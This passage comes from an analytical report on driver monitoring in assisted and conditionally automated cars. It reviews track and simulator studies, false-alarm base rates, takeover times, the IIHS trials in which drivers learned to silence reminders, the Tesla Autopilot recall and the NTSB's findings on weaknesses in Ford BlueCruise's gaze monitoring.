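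Detecting a wandering mind is harder. *EyeCue* (2026) combines gaze data with video from the driver's viewpoint to recognize cognitive distraction. It classified 74% of clips correctly with small random errors added to the gaze data, and 71% with errors five times as large. More precise eye tracking would therefore probably not improve it much.

It is even less clear whether cameras work equally well for everyone. Deans and colleagues write that skin colour and eye opening, among other features, can cause difficulty, and people in the industry told them that covering all drivers remains a challenge. The maker of the RVS-350, a fatigue camera that owners can add to a vehicle, states that it does not work for people with one eye, white eyebrows, or rough scars or wrinkles around the eyebrows. White eyebrows and wrinkles are common among older drivers.

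Without published results from a common test, nobody outside the industry can compare how cars' error rates differ between groups of drivers. Euro NCAP's dossier would not necessarily reveal a difference either, because SD-201 asks for an average across about ten people and suggests including just one whose eyes open 6 to 8 millimetres. If a car never detected that person's distraction but always detected the other nine's, it would average 90%, above the suggested 80%. An assessor should ask for each subject's results.

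### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate detector can be wrong most of the time when the state it looks for is rare. Suppose a driver has a dangerous lapse in 1 of every 1,000 minutes. The detector catches 95% of these lapses and raises a false alarm in 2% of all other minutes. Over 100,000 minutes, or about 1,700 hours, it produces these results:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
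| Minutes with a lapse | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Minutes without a lapse | 1,998 | 97,902 | 99,900 |

Only 95 of the 2,093 alarms, about 4.5%, are correct. The driver hears a false alarm every 50 minutes on average, which is good reason to stop trusting the alarms.

Accuracy on a balanced test does not show how often a detector's alarms would be right when the state it detects is rare. Half of the 484 clips in the *EyeCue* test showed a distracted driver. A detector that was right 74% of the time for both kinds of clip would be right in only about 1 of 350 alarms if it had to find a state that occurs in 1 of 1,000 minutes.

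The false alert rates in SD-201 are much lower than 2% of minutes. With one false alert in 20 hours and a true positive rate of 80%, about half of all alarms would be correct if lapses were as common as in the example. Sleep is presumably much rarer. If a driver fell asleep once in 1,000 hours, a car that matched the suggested values for sleep would raise five false alarms in that time and have a 40% chance of detecting the one real episode. A higher detection rate would normally bring more false alarms, which helps explain why the suggested detection rate is so low.

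Designers can reduce false alarms by requiring a second positive check before the car warns the driver. How much this helps depends on what causes the errors.

| Design | Lapses detected, out of 100 | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 95 | 1,998 | 4.5% |
| Two checks, errors unrelated | 90 | 40 | 69% |
| Two checks, half of the false alarms have a lasting cause | 90 | 1,019 | 8% |

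A second check can catch an error caused by a reflection that lasts a fraction of a second, because the reflection will rarely make the camera misread the driver twice. Sunglasses or an unusual posture will cause the same error again, so for those drivers a second check mostly adds delay.

The figures in the table also hold only if every lapse lasts long enough for both checks. If 40 of the 100 lapses end before the second check, the car detects only about 54. Only some of the missed lapses will have been harmless.

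A longer time limit can similarly improve a car's reported accuracy while leaving more risky glances without a warning, because a glance that ends just before the limit does not count as a miss in the manufacturer's figures. According to the European Commission's report, the most widely recognised limit for a single glance is two seconds, because longer glances significantly increase the risk of a crash. Carmakers objected that warnings after two seconds would annoy drivers who were still aware of the road. Euro NCAP's longer limit avoids many of these warnings.

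## Testing whether a driver who passes can take control

A camera may correctly detect that a driver is watching the road, but researchers can only find out whether she will take control by exposing her to a hazard that the car will not handle. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues tested 106 drivers this way in three test-track experiments (*Automation Expectation Mismatch*, 2018). After 30 minutes of highly reliable assisted driving, the car ahead moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag. Of the 76 drivers in the second and third experiments, 21 (28%) crashed into the object while looking at it.

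### The track experiments

*Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) analysed the same 76 drives in more detail. The participants sat at the wheel of a Volvo XC90 on a rural test road near Gothenburg and followed another car at up to 70 km/h. A safety driver in the back seat stood in for the automation.

Sixteen of the drivers received written instructions and the other 60 had detailed classroom training. All learned that they had to supervise continuously, that the system had limits, and that they could steer or brake at any time. The examples they were given included objects in the lane. Drivers who looked away for too long or too often received a reminder to watch the road. Thirty of them also had to keep their hands on the wheel, and received a first reminder after 5 seconds with their hands off the wheel and a second, with sound, after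 10. These time limits are at least as strict as those in the 2024 text of Regulation 171, which allows 15 seconds before the stronger request.

The object first came into view as the car passed over a crest, about 11 seconds and 206 metres away. The car ahead then hid the object again, and moved aside when the test car was about 3 seconds, or 60 metres, from the object. The test car neither braked nor gave a warning. A driver who took 1.5 seconds to react and then braked at 8 m/s² would still have stopped in time, within about 53 metres.

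| Crashes | Stationary car | Garbage bag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands on the wheel required | 5 of 15 | 4 of 15 | 9 of 30 (30%) |
| Hands on the wheel not required | 3 of 15 | 9 of 31 | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| All drivers | 8 of 30 (27%) | 13 of 46 (28%) | 21 of 76 (28%) |

All but one of the 76 drivers watched the road throughout the last two seconds. A system that checked only where drivers were looking would have passed almost every driver who crashed.

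### Seeing the object without acting

Pipkorn and colleagues used video to time when each driver first seemed surprised, touched the wheel and began to steer. Drivers typically showed surprise about 7.5 seconds before reaching the object, but did not steer until about 1.5 seconds before. The wait was partly reasonable, since the car ahead hid the object for most of that time. But the drivers who crashed kept waiting after the object reappeared. A third of them never touched the wheel, about half never steered, and none braked.

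Victor and colleagues attribute these crashes to drivers seeing the object but wrongly expecting the car to deal with it. When asked afterwards, 95% of the drivers who crashed said they had expected the car to act, although they had been told otherwise. Among the 46 drivers who reported high trust in the car's ability to handle the situation, 21 crashed, while none of the other 30 did.

Pipkorn and colleagues explain the delay with the theory of predictive processing, which holds that the brain constantly predicts sensory input and reacts when a prediction is wrong. An obstacle looks larger as the car approaches it. A driver who expects the car to brake expects this growth to stop, so she tolerates more of it before acting. High-trust drivers began steering a median of 1.1 seconds before reaching the object, compared with 1.9 seconds for low-trust drivers. At 70 km/h, a car travels about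 16 metres in that 0.8-second difference.

This does not explain why 25 of the high-trust drivers avoided the object. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that these drivers had kept predicting how the car ahead would move, while those who crashed followed the drive only in a general way. The experiments did not test that idea. The drivers also rated their trust after the event, so the outcome may have influenced their answers.

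In a study for NHTSA, *Driver Expectations for System Control Errors, Driver Engagement, and Crash Avoidance* (2021), Russell, Atwood and McLaughlin tested 96 people in a modified Infiniti on public roads and a test track. When a slow vehicle suddenly came into view on the track, several drivers did not brake and relied on the adaptive cruise control to slow the car. Some participants had received training that overstated or understated what the car could do. Those with high expectations took their hands off the wheel more on public roads, but the training had no measurable effect on how quickly people responded to the slow vehicle. Better instructions may therefore do little to improve drivers' responses.

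The 2026 simulator study *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* found that drivers made their first relevant manoeuvre later and came closer to a collision in assisted driving than in manual driving. The researchers found only an isolated difference in how soon drivers first looked at a hazard, and suspect that it arose by chance, so the delay seems to come mainly after the driver has looked.

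A driver's gaze on the road may mean something different when the car is steering. According to the 2021 study *Drivers use active gaze to monitor waypoints during automated driving*, people look further ahead and follow each point on the road for a shorter time than when they steer themselves. A monitoring system that records only "eyes on the road" would not distinguish between the two.

### Whether hands on the wheel help

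To isolate the effect of holding the wheel, Pipkorn and colleagues compared the 30 drivers in the third experiment who had to hold it with the 30 who did not. Those holding the wheel did not show surprise or steer any sooner. Holding the wheel saves little time if the driver does not think she needs to steer.

However, the groups were small. Across all 76 drivers, crash rates of 30% and 26% are compatible with the requirement lowering the rate by as much as 17 percentage points or raising it by as much as 25. The result also concerns an object straight ahead, whereas a driver holding the wheel might resist by reflex if the car suddenly steered the wrong way. Pipkorn and colleagues cite a 2017 experiment by Llaneras, Cannon and Green in which drivers who ignored reminders to look at the road then had to hold the wheel. These drivers coped better when the car silently drifted out of its lane.

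*Redesigning Today’s Driving Automation Toward Adaptive Backup Control* (Cabrall, Stapel and colleagues, 2020) reports a simulator experiment at Delft University of Technology that found a benefit even with obstacles ahead. The researchers recruited 91 students and gave each a drive of less than three minutes. A fallen tree blocked the road after about one minute and a stalled motorcycle after about two. In the assisted-driving groups, the car would hit both unless the driver intervened. Throughout the drive, participants had to memorize numbers on a laptop beside them.

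| Assisted driving | No response to the tree | No response to the motorcycle | Time classed as visually distracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands off the wheel | 10 of 13 | 2 of 13 | 76% |
| One hand on the wheel | 2 of 13 | 2 of 13 | 74% |

Cabrall and colleagues suggest that touching the wheel reminds people that they are responsible for steering. This may matter more for a driver who keeps looking at a laptop than for one who is already watching the road, as most drivers on the Swedish track were by the time of the conflict. The studies also measured different things. The Delft researchers counted any steering or braking as a response, however late or weak, so a hand that moved the wheel slightly could count. The difference between the groups had disappeared by the second obstacle, when both had just learned that the car could fail.

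### Predicting who will crash

Although a glance at the object did not separate the drivers who crashed from those who avoided it, their behaviour over the whole drive did so much better. Tivesten, Victor and colleagues (2019), in *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction*, examined the full 30 minutes for 54 drivers from the track experiments. They found three patterns associated with crashing:

- The driver spent little time looking at the road ahead.
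- Her gaze stayed unusually concentrated on the centre of the road.
- She was slow to look back after a reminder.

The first was the most common and applied to 70% of the drivers who crashed. The second is a problem for a monitoring requirement because a driver who stares straight ahead would pass every gaze check described in the UN rules.

An algorithm that combined all three patterns was very good at identifying the drivers who crashed. Tivesten and colleagues say that a car with an eye tracker could run it in real time and reduce or switch off the assistance for a driver at risk. The patent application *System and Method for Detecting and/or Preventing Automation Expectation Mismatch in Vehicle* (2020) describes a simpler version, in which the car signals an elevated risk when the driver's visual attention to the road falls below a threshold.

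A gaze sensor can thus provide more information than the present rules use. Regulations 157 and 171 mostly concern the last few seconds, while the algorithm uses a driver's history. But Tivesten and colleagues developed it with drivers from a single set of experiments, who all faced the same kind of hazard after the same length of drive. An assessor would need results from new drivers in ordinary traffic before relying on it.

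### Using monitoring to trigger help

The Delft researchers also tested an arrangement in which the human drove and the car took over when the monitoring system classed her as distracted. The car then steered to the centre of the lane and gradually slowed down. In one version, it took over whenever the driver looked away. In another, it did so only if it also predicted a collision or a departure from the road.

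Drivers with the backup were classed as distracted 54% of the time, compared with 75% for supervisors and 53% for people driving without automation. Having to steer kept them looking at the road. Cabrall and colleagues also report that supervisors failed to respond to 16 of 52 obstacles (31%), while drivers with the backup failed to notice or try to avoid 3 of 102 (3%).

The collisions tell a less favourable story.

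| How people drove | Hit the tree | Hit the motorcycle | All encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup triggered by eyes alone | 10 of 26 | 2 of 26 | 12 of 52 (23%) |
| Backup triggered by eyes and predicted danger | 20 of 25 | 13 of 25 | 33 of 50 (66%) |
| No automation | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 24 |

Drivers with the backup had 45 collisions. In 19 of them, the driver was trying to avoid the obstacle but could not get control back from the car. Cabrall and colleagues attribute another 18 to malfunctions. In five, they could not tell whether the driver was aware of the obstacle. The 31% and 3% are not directly comparable, because the researchers judged supervisors by their steering and braking but judged drivers with the backup by watching them.

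A programming error that doubled the intended time limits probably contributed. The system classed a driver as distracted after three seconds of looking away, and as attentive again only after four seconds of looking back. The motorcycle appeared about two seconds ahead, so a driver who looked up immediately could reach it before the system classed her as attentive.

Shorter limits might have prevented some of these crashes, but in any system that withholds control from a driver who fails a check, the driver may still recover faster than the car can confirm. The October 2026 proposals for Regulation 185, under which a car would abandon a handover to a user who is not suitably engaged, need to avoid this problem. Their advantage is that the car must then be able to bring itself to a safe stop, whereas the Delft car was programmed to miss the obstacles.

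### Taking over from conditionally automated driving

In conditionally automated driving, the driver may not have looked at the road for a long time, so researchers study what happens after a transition demand. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on the subject and defines takeover time as the interval between the demand and the driver's first conscious input, usually turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10% of the way.

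In one analysis of 520 takeover cases, the average takeover time in each study ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall average of 2.72 seconds. In another analysis, of 1,143 cases from four manufacturers, the average was 1.14 seconds. Such averages can mislead because most drivers respond fairly quickly and a minority take much longer. Drivers also tend to take longer when they have more time available, so a slow response does not always mean that the driver could not have responded faster.

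A driver's first input only starts the takeover. Liang and colleagues compared the time budgets that researchers had recommended with the takeover times they had measured. On average, drivers needed 2.65 seconds to begin and had another 6 seconds to bring the situation under control. Regulation 157 requires at least 10 seconds between an unanswered takeover demand and the start of a minimum risk manoeuvre, slightly more than the 8.65-second total. That minimum therefore looks reasonable for an average driver, though a slow driver, or one facing a complicated scene, could need longer.

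Liang and colleagues find that outcomes improve as the time budget grows beyond the takeover time, then get worse when it becomes unnecessarily long, partly because a driver who sees no reason for a takeover demand may treat it as a false alarm. Many experiments allow seven seconds. Some researchers consider that too short because drivers still have a poor grasp of the situation, and others consider it too long at 80 km/h.

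How well a person drives after taking over is harder to measure than how soon she starts. Liang and colleagues found 38 indicators and no accepted standard. A driver who brakes abruptly can keep a long distance from the vehicle ahead, which scores well on one measure, but the braking may be uncomfortable for her passengers or dangerous for the car behind.

The difference between the speed and quality of a takeover affects what monitoring can predict. According to Liang and colleagues, signs of physical readiness and visual attention are consistently validated predictors of takeover time. If a car detects that a driver's hands are off the wheel and she is looking at her lap, she will probably respond later. But the time people need to get their hands and feet ready changes little from one scene to another, perhaps because these movements are largely reflexes, so a driver may grip the wheel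 quickly before she understands the traffic.

In *Impact of SA-related visual characteristics on driver takeover reaction time*, Wan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tried to predict drivers' reaction times from their eye movements. Drivers in a simulator watched videos or read news and sent messages until the car asked them to take over. The researchers combined pupil size, the length of fixations and the length of the eyes' jumps between them, all from the five seconds before the request. The best model, which also used other information, classified reaction times correctly in 82% of test cases.

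That figure probably represents 18 correct answers out of 22, since the researchers set aside a fifth of their 108 valid trials for testing. They split the trials at random, so the model may have learned from other trials by the same people. They had already excluded 15 of the 42 participants because of problems with data quality, even though everyone wore eye-tracking glasses, which are closer to the eyes than any camera in a car. Most importantly, Wan and colleagues measured how soon drivers pressed a "takeover" button, not how well they drove afterwards.

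Their measurements are also much finer than the availability criteria in Regulation 157, which all of these drivers could meet by blinking and moving. Blinking and moving are good evidence that a driver is awake enough to receive a transition demand, but they provide little basis for predicting whether she will respond in one second or eight, and even less for predicting whether she will change lanes safely.

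Some of the relevant differences between drivers are lasting rather than momentary. *Highly automated driving*, a study from December 2025, related collisions during takeovers to participants' mental abilities. Working memory, the ability to hold and use information for a short time, was the most important factor in success, followed by hand-eye coordination and driving experience. A camera that detects whether a driver is awake does not measure working memory. The study also found that drivers with better impulse control were more likely to crash, a surprising result that needs to be replicated.

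Researchers are trying to predict takeover performance more directly. *ViE-Take*, which presents a 2025 dataset on how drivers' emotions affect takeover safety, argues that a car should estimate whether a particular driver can handle a particular takeover. The 2026 review *Driver state detection and recognition in conditional automated driving* lists anger and frustration alongside distraction, drowsiness and fatigue as influences on takeover quality. A driver angered by a message could pass every check in Regulation 157 and still take over badly.

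### What a failed check shows

The usual signs still have some value. A driver with her eyes closed cannot see a hazard, and one reading a phone can respond only after she looks up or something alerts her. Evidence from everyday traffic supports the two-second limit on glances, beyond which crash risk rises significantly. Cabrall and colleagues trace the limit to a 2006 American analysis of 100 cars that recorded their drivers.

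Such recordings matter because they include real crashes. Bärgman and Victor (2019) used rear-end crashes from a larger American collection to simulate how the outcomes would change if drivers looked away from the road at different times or for different lengths of time. This "what-if" method can also show whether an assistance system that prevents some crashes causes others by encouraging drivers to look away.

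The experiments support the proxy too. Low attention to the road was the most common warning sign among the Swedish drivers who crashed, and supervisors in Delft missed obstacles while spending three-quarters of their time distracted. Liang and colleagues report that sleepiness dulls perception and slows movement. If a working sensor detects that a supervisor is asleep or has been looking at her lap for five seconds, there is good reason for the car to treat her as unable to supervise at that moment, without waiting for proof that she would crash.

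A failed check is weaker evidence that the driver cannot take control if the sensor is wrong, if she was looking away for a good reason, or if she has since looked back. In conditionally automated driving, a failed check is informative if the driver shows no sign of being awake, but not if she only looks away before the system issues a transition demand.

### Why a pass is weaker evidence

Suppose that 100 drivers supervising assisted cars meet an obstacle that their cars do not detect. Ten are looking away and fail the gaze check, and nine of them crash. The other 90 pass, and 28% of them crash. The 28% is the crash rate from the Swedish track experiment, and the other numbers are hypothetical.

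| | Avoid the obstacle | Crash | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail the check | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Pass the check | 65 | 25 | 90 |
| All drivers | 66 | 34 | 100 |

Without the check's result, an observer would give a driver a 66% chance of avoiding the obstacle. Failing the check lowers that to 10%, while passing raises it only to 72%. Drivers who passed the check also account for 25 of the 34 crashes, because far more drivers pass than fail. So even if an investigator found that most drivers in such crashes had their eyes on the road, that would not show that looking away was harmless.

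A pass is more informative when more drivers would otherwise fail. If 50 of the 100 were looking away and crashed at the same rate as before, the overall chance of avoiding the obstacle would be 41%, so a pass that raised it to 72% would be quite informative. As reminders get more drivers to look ahead, looking ahead becomes less useful for telling careful supervisors from complacent ones. The drivers may be safer as a group, but the check can no longer identify those who are still at risk.

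The track experiments cannot show how much safer the reminders made these drivers, because all 76 received them when they looked away and there was no comparison group without them. The 28% is the share of drivers who crashed despite the reminders, not the reminders' failure rate, since the share without them might have been much higher.

Victor and colleagues focus more on changing the car than the check, concluding that the car should either not rely on the driver or be designed to make unmistakably clear that it only assists and that the driver must lead. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that designers may have to aim for drivers to have fairly low trust in the system, and that drivers may need to apply some force to the wheel rather than just hold it. Their experiment tested neither idea, and people who trust a system too little may switch it off.

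### What tracks and simulators leave uncertain

The 28% applies to a rare event in which the car misses an obstacle and gives no warning. Estimating the risk of crashing on a journey would also require knowing how often such events happen. Because the sample was only 76 drivers, the true proportion under the same conditions could plausibly lie between about 19% and 39%. Pipkorn and colleagues expect that drivers would have responded earlier if they had been warned earlier, so the proportion might be considerably lower in a car with an effective collision warning.

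The setting may also have affected the drivers. They knew they were in a study, a test leader sat in the car, and the only other traffic was the car ahead. Some may have assumed that the researchers would keep them safe, which would make them slower to act. But they had also just been told about the system's limits and knew that someone was watching, which should have made them more careful than an owner driving home from work.

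Simulators avoid the danger but are less realistic. Cabrall and colleagues describe the handling of their desktop simulator as "slippery", and advise readers to compare results between conditions rather than rely on the absolute numbers. Liang and colleagues warn that takeover times in real cars can differ substantially from those in simulators.

Neither method shows how drivers behave after months of use. In the American experiment, Russell and colleagues found that drivers kept their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road more after the surprise than before. Owners may supervise their cars more carefully than these participants did if the car failed last week, and less carefully if it has not failed for a year.

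## Testing what monitoring changes in ordinary driving

Owners use assisted driving for months, long enough to learn how the monitoring works as well as how the car drives. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organization that American insurers fund, studied this with the AgeLab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in two trials that each lasted a month. *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes both trials.

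### A month in a Volvo or a Tesla

In the first trial, 29 volunteers each drove a 2017 Volvo S90 for four weeks. Its assisted-driving system, Pilot Assist, required them to keep their hands on the wheel. The cars received two software updates during the three-year trial, so the researchers divided the drivers into three groups. One drove before either update, one after the first update improved lane centring, and one after the second changed the attention reminders.

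All three groups ate, groomed themselves and used electronics more often with Pilot Assist on than when driving unassisted. The first two groups were more distracted in the second half of the month than in the first. The group with the new reminders did not become more distracted, but its drivers were distracted more than 30% of the time with the system on.

The new reminders may have kept distraction from growing, but the groups differed in their drivers as well as their software. After the second group, the researchers recruited only people who drove a lot on highways. Ian Reagan, who led the study, said his team could not be sure that the updates caused the differences.

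Reagan also led an earlier study of Pilot Assist. According to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month as at the start. Once they were used to the system, they were more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually.

The second trial studied the reminders. Fourteen people who had never used assisted driving drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. At the time, Tesla's Autopilot relied entirely on a torque sensor in the steering wheel. When the sensor detected no hands on the wheel for a short time, the car showed an icon, a flashing blue light and a message to apply a slight turning force to the wheel. The driver could end the reminder by nudging the wheel, tapping the indicator stalk or turning a dial on the wheel. If she did none of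 these, the alarms escalated until the car slowed to a stop and locked her out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Distance with Autopilot on | Just over 12,000 miles (19,000 km) |
| Attention warnings | 3,858 |
| Warnings with at least one hand on the wheel | About half |
| Average time to respond | About 3 s |
| Warnings that escalated | 72 |
| Escalations that ended in a lock-out | 16, including 12 by one driver |
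| Initial reminders per 1,000 miles, first to fourth week | Up 26% |
| Rate of escalations, first to fourth week | Down 64% |

### Better engaged, or better at answering

So drivers received more reminders as the month went on, but let fewer of them escalate. They may have become more engaged, and so returned their attention to the road sooner after a reminder. Or they may have learned the smallest response that would silence the alert, and used it to continue what they were doing.

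The average initial reminder became about half a second shorter after the first week, but drivers did not necessarily spend less time being reminded. If the average fell from 3.3 to 2.8 seconds, for example, 26% more reminders per mile would still mean 7% more reminder time per mile.

Drivers' behaviour around the reminders favours the less reassuring explanation. During each alert and in the ten seconds before and after it, they increasingly looked away from the road, did other things and had both hands off the wheel. They also took their hands off again sooner after the alert stopped. IIHS president David Harkey concluded that people can learn that "paying attention means nudging the steering wheel every few seconds".

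But half of the warnings went to drivers who already had a hand on the wheel. A driver who responds faster to such a warning may only have learned how firmly to push on the wheel, so her faster response isn't evidence that she was more or less attentive. The ten-second periods also exclude the rest of the drive. The trial had only 14 drivers and no group that drove without reminders, so it cannot show how attentive these drivers would have been if they hadn't been reminded.

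Drivers who have only learned to silence the alert may still be safer than drivers without one, because the reminders limit how long they look away at a time. IIHS notes that longer lapses carry a greater crash risk, but that short lapses can become so frequent that the attentive time between them is of little benefit.

Better measurements could separate the two explanations.

| Measurement | If drivers are better engaged | If they have learned to silence the alert |
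|---|---|---|
| Time spent looking at the road over the whole drive | Rises | Stays the same or falls |
| Behaviour once a reminder stops | They keep watching the road | They soon return to the other activity |
| Length of lapses when the car changes the reminder interval without notice | Changes little | Follows the new interval |
| Effect of no longer accepting a nudge without a look at the road | Small | More reminders escalate until drivers learn the new response |
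| Response to a hazard that arrives without a reminder | Sooner | No sooner |

The Tesla trial provides evidence only on behaviour after a reminder. A carmaker could test the effect of a different interval fairly cheaply by sending different software to randomly chosen cars. Responses to hazards are much harder to study but matter most, since 28% of the drivers in the Swedish track experiments crashed into an object while looking at it.

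### Deceiving the sensor and silencing the warnings

A driver can satisfy the torque sensor by nudging the wheel without looking up, which the system allows. A weight on the rim can also satisfy it, with no hand on the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary* (2026) notes that IIHS now tests whether a weight can defeat a car's hands-on requirement.

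The same report describes a fatal Tesla crash in Williston, Florida. Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes before the crash and had detected force from the driver's hands for only 25 seconds of that time. The driver did not need a weight on the steering wheel to keep Autopilot on, because the system allowed long periods without any input. The NTSB asked six carmakers to find a better way to measure driver engagement, and it considers one carmaker's response unacceptable.

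Annoyance gives drivers a motive to defeat or disable the monitoring. In the Tesla trial, the car issued a warning about every 5 km, or every three minutes at 100 km/h. Half of the warnings came when the driver had a hand on the wheel, so about once every six minutes she would have been told to do something she was already doing. A weight on the wheel would have stopped those warnings, along with the ones she needed. These figures do not show how many drivers act on that motive.

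Drivers do not seem to object to monitoring in principle. IIHS's *Consumers want safeguards with partial automation* reports a survey that found high acceptance of most of the types of driver monitoring it covered. People who accept the idea of a camera may still lose patience with one that often misjudges them, so such a survey is a poor substitute for asking owners after several months of use.

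A trial in which participants cannot switch off a warning may overstate its effect among owners who can. A driver who switches the warning off on every trip gets no benefit from it, even if the sensor passed all its tests. The EU's distraction warning comes back on at every start, so recording how many drivers switch it off again, and how soon, would give a useful measure of acceptance.

### How Euro NCAP takes acceptance into account

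Euro NCAP tries to discourage irritating systems before they reach many owners. Its drivers test cars on roads in several European countries, and from 2026 these tests focus on reliability and user acceptance, according to Euro NCAP's *On-road driving*.

If the test driver's notes show serious problems with irrelevant warnings, Euro NCAP can withhold points the car would otherwise have earned through the dossier and spot checks. A manufacturer therefore risks losing points if it tries to pass the glance tests by making its car warn at the slightest movement.

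The longer such a drive is, the more it can reveal. Euro NCAP now tests speed-limit recognition over more than 2,000 km in at least three countries, up from a 100 km route. At an average of 80 km/h, 2,000 km takes 25 hours. If Euro NCAP assessed monitoring over the same distance, a car that just met the suggested limit of one false long-distraction alert in 20 hours would produce about one. Five or more would be strong evidence of a problem, because such a car would produce that many in only about 1% of drives.

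Judging a distraction warning is harder than judging a displayed speed limit. Euro NCAP can compare the displayed limit with the actual signs, which its sensors record, but there is no equivalent record of what a driver was paying attention to. The test driver is also an experienced evaluator who will soon hand the car back. Her notes can show which warnings were plainly wrong, but not whether an owner would switch the system off after three months of commuting.

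### The IIHS safeguard ratings

IIHS rates the safeguards of assisted-driving systems as good, acceptable, marginal or poor, on the principle that drivers should have their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel or ready to grab it. For a good rating, IIHS requires the car to monitor both the driver's gaze and hand position, and to use visual and audible alerts when the driver's attention is not on the road. The rating also covers emergency procedures and how far the system keeps the driver involved.

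IIHS (2024) published the first ratings in March 2024 and found that many cars did not adequately monitor whether the driver was looking at the road or prepared to take control. Many reminders came too late or were too weak to regain the attention of a driver whose mind had wandered. McClallen (2024) lists the Ford Mustang Mach-E, Genesis G90, Mercedes-Benz C-Class, Tesla Model 3 and Volvo S90 among the cars rated poor.

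No system did well in every category, but at least one system did well in each. IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* takes this as a sign that solutions already exist, some of which may need only a software update. Each rating applies only to the model tested, and software updates quickly make the ratings outdated. For example, IIHS tested Tesla software from before the December 2023 recall.

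These ratings assess how a car is designed to supervise its driver, not how owners behave after months of use. A good rating would still rule out some of the weaknesses seen in the Tesla trial, because a torque sensor alone cannot monitor where the driver is looking.

The ratings also reward designs that keep the driver steering. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* reports that drivers are more inclined to take an active role when they can steer without switching the system off. The NTSB explains that such systems follow the lane less precisely, and that drivers who notice this rely on the system less. The benefit is limited to systems that require hands on the wheel.

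### The Tesla Autopilot recall

On 12 December 2023, Tesla filed a recall of all its models with any version of Autopilot. According to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), Tesla did so after discussions with the agency, which had investigated crashes and driver engagement. The recall's official subject was "Autopilot Controls Insufficient to Prevent Misuse", and the remedy was a software update.

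NHTSA closed that investigation in April 2024 and opened a review of whether the update was adequate. It listed 20 crashes and said the review would cover misuse, drivers' confusion about which mode the car was in, and use in places the system was not designed for. To judge from these crashes whether the update failed, NHTSA would also need to know how far the updated cars had travelled with Autopilot on and how often they had crashed before the update.

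NHTSA's own tests provide more direct evidence about the monitoring. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reports that, with the cabin camera obscured, the agency could not find any difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began. This suggests that drivers get warnings no sooner than before the recall if the camera is covered or blocked, but it is little evidence about updated cars whose cameras have a clear view.

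Drivers could also avoid part of the remedy that was supposed to prevent misuse. Auto Dealer Today's *Tesla Recall Over Autopilot Probed* (2024) reports that they had to opt in to that part and could later reverse it. Drivers who most want to avoid supervision are presumably the least likely to accept it.

By January 2026, 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars (nearly 99%) had received the remedy, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). This figure does not measure the remedy's effect. NHTSA does not appear to have announced the outcome of its review.

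### What investigators found in Ford BlueCruise

Ford's BlueCruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on selected highways and monitors them with a camera. The NTSB examined the system after two fatal crashes in 2024 and published its findings on 31 March 2026. The NTSB considers Ford's combination of gaze and steering-wheel sensors better than measuring steering-wheel torque alone, but it found two weaknesses in the gaze monitoring.

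BlueCruise issued an alert after the driver had looked away from the road for five seconds without a break, but a forward look of only 0.2 seconds normally restarted the count. A driver could therefore look away for 4.9 seconds, glance at the road for 0.2 seconds and repeat this indefinitely, looking away 96% of the time without receiving an alert.

Data from one of the cars, in San Antonio, show a milder version of this pattern in the last five seconds before impact.

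| Where the driver looked | Duration |
|---|---|
| Central display | 1.4 s |
| Road | 0.4 s |
| Central display | 1.6 s |
| Road | 0.4 s |
| Central display | 1.0 s |
| Road | 0.2 s |

The driver looked at the road for one second in total, yet the system classified him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence. Each of his glances away from the road lasted less than two seconds, so a strict limit on the length of a single glance would not have flagged him either.

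NTSB calculates that the driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds, well above Euro NCAP's 10-second threshold for accumulated glances. This version of BlueCruise had no strategy for such repeated short glances, which UN Regulation 171 requires.

It is less certain that another warning would have helped. The car had already issued two alerts, 29 and 8 seconds before the crash, and he looked away again after both. The alerts interrupted his distraction without ending it, much as many did in the Tesla trial.

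The other weakness is that monitoring can miss objects between the driver and the road. In the Philadelphia crash, the monitoring data showed the driver looking towards the windscreen for the last five seconds before impact, but an image from the camera showed her holding a rectangular object, probably a phone, near the top of the steering wheel.

Investigators reproduced her position in a stationary car of the same model and asked a test driver to look at markers on the windscreen and dashboard, and at a phone held upright or sideways above the wheel. Whenever he looked at the phone, the system classified his gaze as directed at the windscreen. The camera sat on the steering column, facing him, and could not see what lay between the top of the wheel and the glass. The system correctly recognized when he looked at the dashboard just below the windscreen.

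The test involved one person, who was about 8 cm taller than the driver in the crash. But the cause is the position of the camera, so other drivers could probably hide a phone in the same way, with or without meaning to. The system measured gaze direction correctly, so better eye tracking would not solve the problem. The system also needs to detect the phone or the driver's hands around it.

The NTSB recommended that Ford change the monitoring in its new vehicles to warn about accumulated short glances away from the road, distinguish looking at the road from looking at objects in front of it, and time alerts to keep glances away short. It asked NHTSA to require the same of all new cars capable of assisted driving. The United States has no performance standard for these monitoring systems, although the NTSB recommended one in 2020.

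Ford responded that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", according to WardsAuto. This is consistent with the board's criticism, which is about how the monitoring was designed.

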